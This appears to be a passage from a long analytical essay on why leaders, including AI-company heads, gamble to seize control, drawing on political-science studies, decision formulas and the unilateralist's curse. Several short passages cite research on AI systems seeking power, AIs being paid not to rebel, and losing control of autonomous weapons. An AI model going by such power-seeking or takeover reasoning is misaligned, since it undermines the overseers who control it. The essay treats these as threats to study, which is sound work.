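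Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, studied how the risk of losing office affects whether leaders start international crises, using data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. The influence could run both ways, because an insecure leader may be more or less likely to start a crisis, and the crisis itself may bring him down. They therefore first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from facts such as his age and how long leaders in his country usually last, then tested whether leaders at greater estimated risk started more crises. They also did the reverse, estimating the risk of a crisis and then testing whether it affected the risk of losing office.

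Insecure leaders started fewer crises. The average leader had about a 1% chance of starting one in a given year, and leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to do so as leaders with a high risk. Leaders who were likely to start a crisis were also more likely to lose office, which counts against the idea that leaders benefit from a crisis because the public rallies behind them. Victory did help leaders stay in power, as the theory that endangered leaders "gamble for resurrection" by starting conflicts requires, but leaders in danger of losing office did not start crises more often.

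One explanation, which other political scientists had suggested earlier, is that secure leaders are more likely to stay in power after losing a war. A ruler whose generals depend on him may survive a defeat that would force an elected prime minister from office. This applies to a greedy ruler as much as to an ideologically committed one, so it could explain part of the extra conflict under personalist rule even if personalist rulers had the same character as other leaders.

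Chiozza and Goemans also found that democratic leaders were about half as likely as autocrats to start a crisis, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the risk of losing office. So elected leaders may be peaceful more because they could lose office than because of their temperament, and a strong company board might restrain a chief executive in the same way.

Overall, leaders of regimes in turmoil were about as likely as autocrats to start a crisis, but they were more likely to start one than autocrats with the same risk of losing office. Turmoil seems to push leaders towards conflict, while fear of losing power holds them back. A revolutionary who survives the first years and removes his rivals may lose much of that fear. His country might then become more aggressive even though his beliefs have not changed.

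These results depend on debatable assumptions. Chiozza and Goemans assume, for example, that a leader's age affects conflict only through his chance of staying in office, although an old ruler may be more impatient to secure his place in history. They also estimate how much danger a leader was in, which may differ from how much danger he thought he was in. A leader who believes history is on his side might underestimate the danger.

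*Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) distinguishes between ways of losing office. A leader who expects to lose an election has a comfortable retirement to protect and little to gain from a war, but one who expects a coup may face prison or death and has much more reason to fight. Many revolutionary leaders have good reason to fear a violent end, so going to war to keep power may still tempt some of them, even though it seemed rare among leaders in general.

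### How much of a leader's effect is luck

The methods described so far are ways to explain why some leaders see more conflict in office than others, but some of that variation is luck. Historians may later call a leader aggressive because he took office just before a neighbouring state collapsed, or peaceful because he took office just after his country settled an old border dispute.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested how much luck can look like leadership. They studied economic growth rather than war, but the problem is the same. They calculated how much of the variation in countries' growth they could explain by knowing who was in power, then shuffled the leaders. Suppose a country had three rulers, who governed for ten years, four years and one year. Berry and Fowler kept each ruler's term the same length but put the rulers in a random order, so that each could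 be credited with growth from years when someone else was in charge. They did this 1,000 times for all the countries in their data, which run from 1876 to 2010.

The identity of the leader accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth in the real data, and for 24.4% on average when the leaders were shuffled. Almost nine tenths of leaders' apparent influence therefore remained even when many of them were in the wrong years. This is partly because good and bad years come in streaks, so any ruler who governs for a decade is likely to coincide with a boom or slump.

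The small remainder is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles matched growth better than the real order of leaders did. Differences between leaders also affect the shuffled figures, so the result doesn't mean that nine tenths of what real leaders achieve is luck. Berry and Fowler used simulated data to correct for this and estimated that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation better than average would raise yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

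The effect varied with the type of government. In the 35 countries that were always democracies, the real leaders explained outcomes no better than the shuffled ones. In the 29 that were always autocracies, they explained outcomes better, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The evidence was strongest in the 89 countries that had changed between the two. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is consistent with the idea that a leader's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can overrule him. But Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may choose leaders of similar quality, in which case the test would find no effect even if leadership mattered a great deal.

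They also applied the test to the chief executives of major American companies, and found evidence of an effect on only one of nine outcomes, how much cash the firm held. That result could be luck, because nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time if there were no real effects. However, the outcomes measure ordinary business performance, such as cash flow and investment, so they have little bearing on a rare decision that might change who controls a company or a country.

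The clearest evidence that individual rulers matter comes from applying the same method to conquest. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, extended it to rulers before the modern era. They found no substantial effect of European monarchs and ministers on economic growth, but robust evidence that individual Roman emperors affected whether the empire's borders expanded or contracted, especially through defence. A Roman emperor had few formal restraints and commanded an army directly, so his position was closer to a modern personalist ruler's than to a prime minister's.

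Nobody in this group has yet shuffled leaders to study militarized disputes. Disputes also come in streaks, because rival states such as India and Pakistan clash under one government after another. Scores for individual leaders are the most vulnerable to this problem, and Berry and Fowler do not think anyone can confidently estimate a single leader's effect. Colgan's results are safer because he compared a whole class of leaders with the rest, and countries with themselves at other times.

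### How much to credit to the person, and how much to belief

Colgan's 46% gap covers both revolutionary leaders whom a party or an army could restrain and those whom nobody could. Conflict is more likely after revolutions that end in personalist rule, so part of the gap probably comes from the lack of restraints on some leaders.

Another part of the gap is almost certainly due to the leader personally. Former rebels start more disputes even when they never remade their countries, so their neighbours often had no revolution to fear. Colgan and Lucas also found that the leader had a lasting effect on sanctions that the upheaval did not explain. Nobody has measured how large the personal share is. It could be most of the gap or only a small part, with fear, mobilisation and weak checks accounting for the rest.

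The effect of missing restraints is also hard to separate from that of the leader's character. If Colgan and Weeks are right, removing restraints does the most damage when the ruler already wants to challenge other states, so the resulting conflict can't be cleanly divided between the two causes. Security in office probably accounts for some of the extra conflict whatever the ruler is like. Some may also come from the purges, which usually only daring rulers attempt.

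Any part of the gap that is due to the leader could come from risk tolerance, the habit of violence, skill or belief in a cause. Colgan and Weeks write of leaders' "revisionist preferences and high risk tolerance", but a ruler can have revisionist preferences without conviction, for example if he wants his neighbour's oilfields for the money. These findings neither show nor rule out that belief in a cause contributes to the gap.

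Separating a leader's character from circumstances and weak checks would require comparing leaders who took the same route to power and faced the same restraints but held different beliefs. Two commanders from the same rebel army would be suitable if one had fought for a doctrine and the other for land or pay, and if each had written down his aims before he could expect to rule. Kim's study of mass killing comes closest, because it compares revolutionary leaders with each other. It finds that the danger lies with those whose movements held an exclusionary ideology, which suggests looking at what convinced leaders believed as well as how firmly they believed it.

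## Which beliefs make a leader gamble and which make one wait

Suppose one party in a river town is convinced that everybody must move uphill before a flood destroys the town, but most of the town disagrees. The party's leader can wait for the next election or occupy the town hall with her supporters and order the move. If the occupation fails, she will go to prison and nobody will listen to her party again.

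If she expects the flood this spring, the election will come too late, and occupying the town hall may look like the only way to save anyone. If she expects it sometime in the next hundred years, occupying the hall would risk her whole cause to gain a few years. In both cases, she could be equally convinced that the town must move and equally willing to go to prison for it.

### Five beliefs that often come together

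When people talk about a leader's conviction, they may mean that she believes time is short, is certain she is right, thinks only her own group can do the job, thinks the end justifies the means, or hates an enemy. Each of these could make a gamble more tempting, but most can also be a reason to wait.

| Belief | Why it could favour a gamble | Why it could favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of being right | Success seems more valuable, and no doubts hold the leader back | Someone sure that events will prove her right can afford patience |
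| Only our group can do it | Leaving power with anyone else looks like failure | If the group is destroyed, nobody is left to do the work |
| Time is short | The chance will not come again | Hardly any reason, unless haste would spoil the result |
| The end excuses the means | Lies, coups and violence become acceptable | So do humiliating compromises |
| A hated enemy | Hurting the enemy counts as a gain, and a deal feels like treason | A strong enemy is dangerous to provoke |

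A leader can also be certain that her cause is right without being certain that she will win. The party leader could be sure about the flood and still expect the police to clear the town hall within an hour. If her certainty about the cause makes her overrate her chances, she resembles the optimist on the ice, who would turn back if she knew the odds. Otherwise she is closer to the father, who knows the danger and accepts it. The remaining beliefs mostly work like the father's love for his child. They change what a person would gain from success, lose through failure or suffer by doing nothing, and so change the break-even probability, which is the chance of success above which that person would prefer the gamble.

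Most studies measure several of these beliefs at once, and the best experiments test how believers respond to offers of money.

### Values that people refuse to sell

Psychologists call a value sacred when the people who hold it refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits. According to *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, such values can be secular as well as religious, so the nation can be as sacred to one person as the Holy Land is to another.

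Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested whether a better offer would soften people who hold such values. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers and 535 Palestinian refugees in the West Bank and Gaza, along with 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises, but only some ruled them out however much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, and more than 80% of the refugees thought the same about their right to return to their former homes.

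The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to respond to one of three versions of a peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and a Palestinian state would be created. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

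Settlers who strongly preferred not to give up land, but did not consider it sacred, disliked the deal less when it came with money, as an economist would expect. Those who considered the land sacred reported more outrage and more support for violent opposition if the deal included money than if it didn't. The Palestinian samples showed the same pattern. In one version the added benefit was a life free of Israeli violence rather than money, so participants weren't just offended by the mention of cash.

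Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When the deal had Israel give up something sacred to Israelis, the odds that a Palestinian student with absolute views would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. When the Palestinians made such a concession, the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers fell by about three quarters. Participants did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

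The deals were hypothetical, and people can say they support violence without taking part in it. But the researchers also talked to influential people. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told them in 2006 that negotiations about the right of return could begin once Israel apologised for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a former major general in the Israeli air force, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Researchers interviewed leaders in the conflict for *Reframing Sacred Values* to compare their responses with the public's. Hamad and Ben Israel both asked for acknowledgement more than for material terms, though two remarks can't prove that leaders react as their followers do.

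The anthropologist Scott Atran says in a 2018 article for the Library of Social Science that he and his colleagues have also found that material offers can backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. If some company leaders react the same way, a generous payoff might not persuade a founder to give up a mission he considers sacred, and could even make him more stubborn.

Sacred values may make people refuse a deal without making them gamble on an attack. A settler who turns down a hundred billion dollars on his country's behalf can go on living in his house, and the experiment did not measure whether he would risk that house to gain more land.

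### Devoted actors

In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) describes "devoted actors," people who feel inseparable from their group and hold its shared ideals sacred. Such people keep fighting at odds that would make others surrender. His examples include Britain's war cabinet, which decided in May 1940 not to negotiate with Hitler even though it expected to rescue only a fraction of its army from Dunkirk.

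Most of Atran's cases concern people who were attacked or already at war. Devotion explains their endurance better than it explains why anyone starts a conflict. It may help explain why Khomeini fought on in 1982 in a war he had not started.

The oldest of his examples even suggests that devotion can protect people from the temptation of power. According to Plutarch, the Persian king Xerxes offered to make Leonidas of Sparta the sole ruler of Greece if he changed sides, and Leonidas answered that he would rather die for Greece. Plutarch wrote more than five centuries later, so the exchange may be legend, but in it Leonidas refuses supreme power because taking it would betray his cause. He could also die without dooming that cause, because he sent most of the other Greeks away before the end and their cities could carry on without him. A leader who thought nobody else could save Greece would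 have had a much stronger reason to retreat.

Brain scans offer some hints about how devoted actors decide. For *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers scanned supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group allied to al-Qaeda, while they considered how far they would go for various causes. A part of the prefrontal cortex involved in deliberate control was less active when the cause was sacred, which suggests that the supporters relied less on weighing costs against benefits. Applying this to anyone else is risky because the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, as the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out.

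### Moral conviction among ordinary people

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies something much more common that she calls moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue reflects fundamental right and wrong. She measures it by asking people how closely an opinion is tied to their core moral beliefs. For example, a person who opposes nuclear power because she considers it a crime against future generations holds a moral conviction, while someone who opposes it because it is expensive does not.

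In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. In one experiment they placed their chairs farther away. Groups that disagreed about a moral issue also found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling it. These effects remained when the researchers allowed for how extreme, important and certain the participants' opinions were, so moral conviction seems to be more than a strong opinion.

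Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen's study of American opinion about Elián González bears on the idea that the end excuses the means. González was a Cuban boy whom federal agents took from his relatives in Miami in 2000 so that he could return to his father. People who saw where he belonged as a moral question judged the fairness of the government's actions largely by whether they got the outcome they wanted. In a later survey on assisted suicide, Skitka and other colleagues found that people with stronger moral convictions had less trust in the Supreme Court to decide the matter.

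A leader who thinks like this may regard a court or a board as legitimate only while it agrees with him, which would make it easier for him to justify a gamble for control. The participants only gave opinions, though, and had no chance to defy anyone. On the other hand, Skitka and her colleagues found that people with a strong moral objection to torture were better at resisting a group that approved of it, so an employee with similar convictions might refuse to help a leader seize power.

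### Identity, emotion and a hated enemy

Van Orden explains the gambles of revolutionary leaders by their identity and emotions. He tested his model on the beginnings of the Iran–Iraq War, the Gulf War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Korean War, comparing the decisions in each case with the model's predictions and tracing the steps that led to them.

He found strong support in the Iran–Iraq War, where identity and emotion might have mattered. In 1975, Saddam Hussein had personally signed an agreement that gave Iran half of the Shatt al-Arab, the river on the southern part of the border. After the Iranian revolution, Khomeini called on Iraqis to overthrow him. In September 1980, Saddam publicly tore up the agreement and invaded Iran five days later. His government named the war after a seventh-century battle in which Arabs had defeated the Persians, and presented him as the defender of the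 Arab world.

But a ruler without strong feelings might have attacked because Iran's army looked weak, then used historical grievances to justify the war because they would appeal to soldiers. The only other case in which Van Orden found strong support is the Gulf War, which Saddam also started, by invading Kuwait, so the evidence for the model comes mainly from one leader. Van Orden calls his work a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a fuller test.

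The evidence was mixed in the two cases that involved communist governments. Kim Il-sung wanted to invade South Korea in 1949 but needed Stalin's approval. Stalin had at least as much reason as Saddam to hate his enemies, but he refused until early 1950. By then American troops had left South Korea, the communists had won in China and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Even then he would not send his own soldiers to fight on the ground, and he made Kim obtain Mao's consent. Stalin was wrong about the Americans, who came back, but he took the gamble only after waiting for better odds and arranging for others to bear most of the risk.

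### Ideological fanaticism and the worst atrocities

Ideological fanaticism is a more extreme combination of beliefs. An essay that circulated on forums about AI risk defines it by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means, including mass violence. The combination is most dangerous when all three are strong. A Nazi who doubted his doctrine might change his mind, and a hateful person who rejects violence may do little harm. The definition excludes people like Martin Luther King, who had strong moral convictions but listened to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

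Their main historical claim is that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They counted 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths altogether. The ten worst accounted for 181 million, or 68%. The eight include the Holocaust, the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought the Chinese empire. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between states, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

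The count depends on many choices. The essayists included only deliberate mass killing, so they counted the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which they think Stalin worsened on purpose, but not the famines in British India or the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward. They also split the Second World War into three entries. Counting it as one would leave fewer than eight fanatical entries, although the essayists say that the war, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion would still account for most of the deaths. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the eight to seven.

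Some readers argued in the comments that conquests justified by ideology would often have happened anyway. The Mongols killed vast numbers of people without needing to think them evil, and one commenter said that magically ending fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. An essayist replied that this would still be worth doing, since it might have prevented or softened eight of the ten worst atrocities, and that a conqueror who only wants land is more open to a bargain than a fanatic is. The commenter thought the real cause was an imbalance of power, since the Mongols and the European colonisers could do as they liked to weaker peoples. The essayist replied that wars between equals are often worse, and that the values of whoever dominates matter most. The commenter answered that values can change once somebody has power, so it is safer to keep power divided.

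Another reader pointed to the massacre of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged in the name of freedom. The essayist blamed fanatical anti-communism, which he said betrayed liberal principles. Others objected that a Marxist could excuse Stalin in the same way. He answered that liberal states commit such crimes by evading their own safeguards and can later expose the crimes, whereas Leninist doctrine calls for removing those safeguards.

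As this exchange shows, researchers who look for a fanatical motive only after a massacre can usually find one. Colgan's coders avoided this problem by classifying peaceful and aggressive governments under the same rules.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, and a sense of "us" and "them" makes them more likely. In data for 1800 to 2020, Eswaran finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These results partly support the idea that hatred of an enemy makes violence worse. The model also gives some support to the commenters, because the killers in it want land as well.

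The essay's most useful passages on gambles for control are about coups. The essayists note that Lenin, Mao and Khomeini all came to power by force, and suggest that fanatics are more willing to attempt coups and better at them because they are ruthless and loyal to each other. But a list of fanatics who won power leaves out those who never tried. The essayists estimate, very roughly, that between 500 million and a billion people now hold fanatical views, and almost none of them will attempt a coup. They conclude that fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to make the attempt, and that they differ much more in what they would do afterwards.

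One commenter wrote that someone who is certain the long-term stakes are almost infinite can calculate that those stakes justify any means now. The essayists agreed that this was a danger, and it applies directly to people who think their work will decide the future. But such a person wouldn't necessarily gamble, because almost infinite stakes also make ruin almost infinitely bad.

### Believers who could afford to wait

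The Bolsheviks had all three marks of fanaticism, but their doctrine warned against unnecessary risks. In the early 1950s Nathan Leites, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied the writings of Lenin and Stalin to work out what rules Soviet leaders followed. One of the most important was to avoid "adventures". A Bolshevik should not stake the party's existing gains on an uncertain prize, and should not let anger or an enemy's provocation draw him into a fight. He should press forward when the enemy was weak and retreat when the enemy was stronger.

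This rule still allowed some risk. The political scientist Alexander George, who summarised Leites's work in 1969, explained that a Bolshevik could accept a risk of disaster if several steps separated it from his action, because he could still stop in time. This logic permits a slow campaign of pressure but not a single move that could lead straight to disaster. Party leaders also used "adventurism" as an insult against rivals, so their writings may make them look more careful than they were.

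In 1947, the American diplomat George Kennan argued in an article signed "X" that the Kremlin was under "no ideological compulsion to accomplish its purposes in a hurry". Soviet leaders believed that capitalism would eventually destroy itself, and Kennan compared their patience to that of the Church. They felt they had no right to risk what the revolution had already achieved for something that history would bring them anyway. He thought this made them quicker than Napoleon or Hitler to back down when they met force.

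In August 1939, shortly before invading Poland, Hitler told his commanders that everything depended on him, that nobody else would ever have his authority, and that a criminal or a lunatic could kill him at any moment. He also said that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years. If he had instead thought that the German race was bound to triumph within a century under any competent leader, he would have had far less reason to go to war that week.

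In the autumn of 1917, Lenin came to believe that delay would be fatal and told his party to seize power at once. Two of his closest colleagues, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, were also convinced Marxists, but they opposed him because they thought an uprising would stake the party's whole future on one attempt. Lenin won the argument and the uprising succeeded.

A few months later, Germany demanded huge territories in exchange for peace. Many Bolsheviks wanted to fight a revolutionary war instead, hoping that German workers would rise up and join them. Lenin also expected a German revolution, but he said nobody could know when it would come, and that the party had no right to gamble the revolution it had on the chance of another within weeks. At first he was outvoted. Trotsky, who led the negotiations, refused either to sign or to go on fighting, and the Germans resumed their advance.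 On 23 February 1918 Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee accepted even harsher terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March, Russia lost about a third of the old empire's population and most of its coal mines. Germany's defeat that November allowed the Soviet government to cancel the treaty.

Between October and March, Lenin changed his mind about the consequences of waiting, though he was no less certain, ruthless or hostile to capitalists. He also had more to lose, because he now governed the only socialist state in the world, and if it fell he could not count on anyone else to replace it. His belief that his own group was indispensable was therefore a reason for caution, and his belief that the end excused the means allowed him to sign a treaty that many of his comrades considered shameful.

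The doctrine didn't always restrain Lenin. He had been patient in 1918, but in the summer of 1920 the Red Army was winning and a German revolution seemed close, so he took the risk of backing an advance on Warsaw, hoping to carry the revolution to Germany. The Poles routed the Red Army.

The content of a belief therefore matters as well as its strength. A convinced leader who thinks that history is on his side, or that only his organisation can be trusted with the task, has good reason not to risk losing the organisation. He is more likely to gamble if he also believes that a hated or reckless rival is about to win and that he has little time to prevent it.

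## Calculating when seizing control looks worth the risk

Even a leader who fears a rival may decline to gamble if the odds are bad enough, and a short calculation shows how bad they would have to be. Suppose she can either leave things alone or make one attempt to seize control. She gives a value to leaving things alone (L), to success (S) and to failure (F). If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F to her on average. She is indifferent when that average equals L, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

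p = (L − F) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose the party leader in the river town values a saved town at 10, and prison and a drowned town at 0. If the flood may be a hundred years away, waiting for the election might be worth 9, so she should occupy the town hall only if her chance of success is above 90%. If she expects the flood this spring, waiting might be worth 1, and any chance above 10% is enough.

Every value here and in the examples below is an invention to show how the arithmetic works, and none describes a real person.

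The formula gives a high threshold when life without the gamble is already good, or when failure is terrible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion about future AI systems that choose whatever has the best average outcome. Most of them would find near-absolute power worth seeking, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. The same reasoning applies to a person who chooses this way.

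### A founder who wants money

A founder has $10 billion. If he tries to seize control and fails, he will keep $1 million. If he succeeds, he will have $10 trillion.

Under Bernoulli's formula, every tenfold change in wealth matters equally. Failure takes the founder down four such steps, from $10 billion to $1 million, and success takes him up three, so he breaks even at a 4/7 chance of success, or about 57%. If failure left him with $50,000, the threshold would be 64%. If it left him with nothing, he would need to be certain of success, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

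Now suppose each dollar counts equally for him, however many he has. Failure would cost him almost $10 billion and success would gain him almost $10 trillion. His threshold is therefore about 0.1%, so he would accept even a 99.8% chance of ruin.

Hardly anyone who spends money on himself values $10 trillion a thousand times as much as $10 billion, because nobody can enjoy a thousand times as many houses. But a founder who wants to buy malaria drugs for the poor might, since the larger sum can treat a thousand times as many people, as long as that many need treatment. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made a similar argument that people who mean to give their money away should be far more willing to risk it. A billionaire with a generous purpose may therefore take risks that a selfish one would avoid.

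The value a founder places on money could also have a ceiling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AI systems to value resources this way, so that paying them not to rebel would be cheap. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. An AI with a ceiling would accept far less, and one in the proposal would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything. Forethought also thinks that diminishing returns to resources are plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

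Under one of the proposal's less cautious curves, the founder would get 63% of the greatest possible satisfaction with $1 million and practically all of it with $10 billion, so success would add nothing he could notice.

| How the founder values money | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | About 0.1% |
| Every tenfold increase counts equally | About 57% |
| Satisfaction approaches a ceiling | Practically 100% |

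All three rows use the same sums of money. Economists measure risk tolerance by the bend in such a curve, so the claim that a billionaire would never gamble is a claim about the shape of his curve.

### A leader with a mission

A mission-driven leader judges outcomes by who ends up controlling the technology. Suppose two such leaders score the outcomes from 0 to 1. The soloist thinks shared control would be good and her own slightly better, so she scores them 0.9 and 1. The partner thinks power should be shared, so he scores shared control 1 and his own control only 0.6. Both fear the same rival, whose control they score 0.1. If either leader tries to seize control and fails, the rival takes over.

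Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of winning even if neither leader acts, and that control is shared otherwise. Leaving things alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to the soloist, so her break-even probability is (0.82 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 80%. If the rival's chance is 80%, leaving things alone is worth only 0.26 to her, and her break-even probability falls to about 18%.

If the rival's chance is 10%, leaving things alone is worth 0.91 to the partner. A successful seizure is worth only 0.6 to him, so he would not gamble even if he were certain to win. If the rival's chance is 80%, leaving things alone is worth 0.28, and he would gamble if his own chance of success were above 36%.

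| Chance that the rival wins anyway | Soloist's threshold | Partner's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | Never gambles |
| 50% | 44% | 90% |
| 80% | 18% | 36% |
| 95% | 4% | 9% |

The partner won't gamble at any odds until the rival's chance of winning passes about 44%. If he expects the rival to win, he will accept odds that a soloist who isn't worried about the rival would refuse, even though she wants sole control and he doesn't. In this example, fear of the rival increases risk-taking more than love of power does.

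The conclusion depends on the soloist having only a mild taste for power. If she scored shared control at 0.3 instead of 0.9, her threshold would be 20% even with the rival's chance at only 10%. A leader who regards sharing as nearly as bad as defeat can be tempted to seize control even when a rival poses little threat. Some beliefs that often accompany conviction would have this effect, especially the belief that nobody else can do the job.

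The threshold also depends on how much failure would damage the cause. Suppose the soloist's failure would raise the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, instead of handing him control for certain. Failure would then be worth 0.66, and her threshold would drop from 80% to 47%. If failure harmed only her and left the cause unchanged, trying would be worthwhile at any odds under the formula, unless she also counted personal costs such as prison. So a selfless leader whose movement could easily survive him has less reason for caution than Lenin had in 1918, when he thought nobody else would carry on if his government fell.

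*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical war in which military leaders estimate that giving superhuman AI systems more autonomy over weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of the systems, while refusing carries a 99% chance of defeat. It suggests that rational leaders may then accept the 10% chance of human extinction. If victory is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the weapons guarantee victory as long as control holds, taking the risk is worth 0.9. A leader would decline only if defeat seemed about nine tenths as good as victory. Very few people at war rate defeat that highly, though many people who have lost a war go on to live ordinary lives.

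### When the leader has the odds wrong

The formula gives the chance of success that a leader needs. She must compare it with her actual chance, which she may overestimate. A soloist with a threshold of 80% who thinks her plan is 85% likely to work will go ahead, even if its true chance is 30%.

The soloist can also be wrong about the rival, and this error changes the threshold. Suppose she knows that her plan has a 40% chance of success, but believes the rival's chance is 80% when it is really 10%. She compares 40% with a threshold of 18% and acts. On the true figures, waiting was worth 0.82 to her and the gamble is worth 0.46, so she has given up almost half the value of waiting without misjudging her own abilities.

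Joseph Rotblat may have made an error of this kind. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the Polish physicist realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. He was not seeking control over anyone, but he reasoned as the partner did. He disliked the weapon and feared that a worse group would have it first.

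Overestimating a rival may lead some leaders to act. Other leaders' underestimates don't cancel this out, because leaders who underestimate him do nothing.

### Five well-meaning people

Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants only the common good and acts if she thinks the action would do more good than harm, but they all judge with some error. A harmful action will happen if even one person overrates it enough.

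If each of N people wrongly approves of a harmful act with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the heads of five AI companies each have the means to seize control, and each would do so only if it seemed best for humanity. Suppose also that seizing control would be harmful, and that each of them independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one makes the attempt. With ten such people, that chance would be 65%.

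Bostrom and colleagues use a model in which people's errors in judging an act follow a bell curve. If the act's net harm is as large as the typical error, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving of it, and among four people the chance that at least one acts is about a half. They compare this to an auction in which bidders have to guess what an item is worth, and the winner's guess is usually too high because the highest guess wins.

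Nobody in the model is greedy or biased towards action, so replacing every self-interested leader with an altruist would not remove the danger. Most of the real examples involve people who meant no harm. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

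A seizure of power differs from the model in two ways. An attempt may fail, so the 41% is only the chance that somebody tries. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the act is equally good or bad whoever does it, whereas each leader is likely to think that control would be safest in her own hands. This second difference makes an attempt more likely, since five leaders could agree that nobody else should seize control and each make an exception for herself.

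Each leader should demand more than a bare belief that acting would be good. She should consider that if she were the only one in favour, she would usually be mistaken. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the five leaders would have to err only about 2% of the time. A majority vote works even better if their errors are independent, because the chance that at least three of the five are wrong at once is less than 1%. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, a vote doesn't help, but the curse is also weaker because they err together.

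Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the people able to act may be skewed, because others could have gained that ability but chose not to, having judged the whole project a bad idea. People who thought AI too dangerous to build don't run AI companies, so a vote among the five heads would leave them out.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a collective action problem for every kind of agent, and that agents who know they are fallible will be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues would agree about ideally rational agents, who allow for the curse without needing to communicate. A leader with strong convictions and some self-doubt could also allow for it, but a fanatic could not, because someone who is absolutely certain sees no fallibility to allow for.

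Another objection is that many changes people now value began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that general conformity might not have made the past better. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures towards obedience may have been so strong in the past that some extra defiance helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, builds on their concession.

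The reply applies more strongly to gambles for control than to leaks. After Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, people could still argue about them, prosecute him or vote against the war. A leader who gained power that nobody could check would have removed the means of correcting her mistake.

### Teams that race each other

So far each leader has decided whether to make one big attempt, but a leader may also take a smaller risk each month by cutting corners to stay ahead of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

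Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

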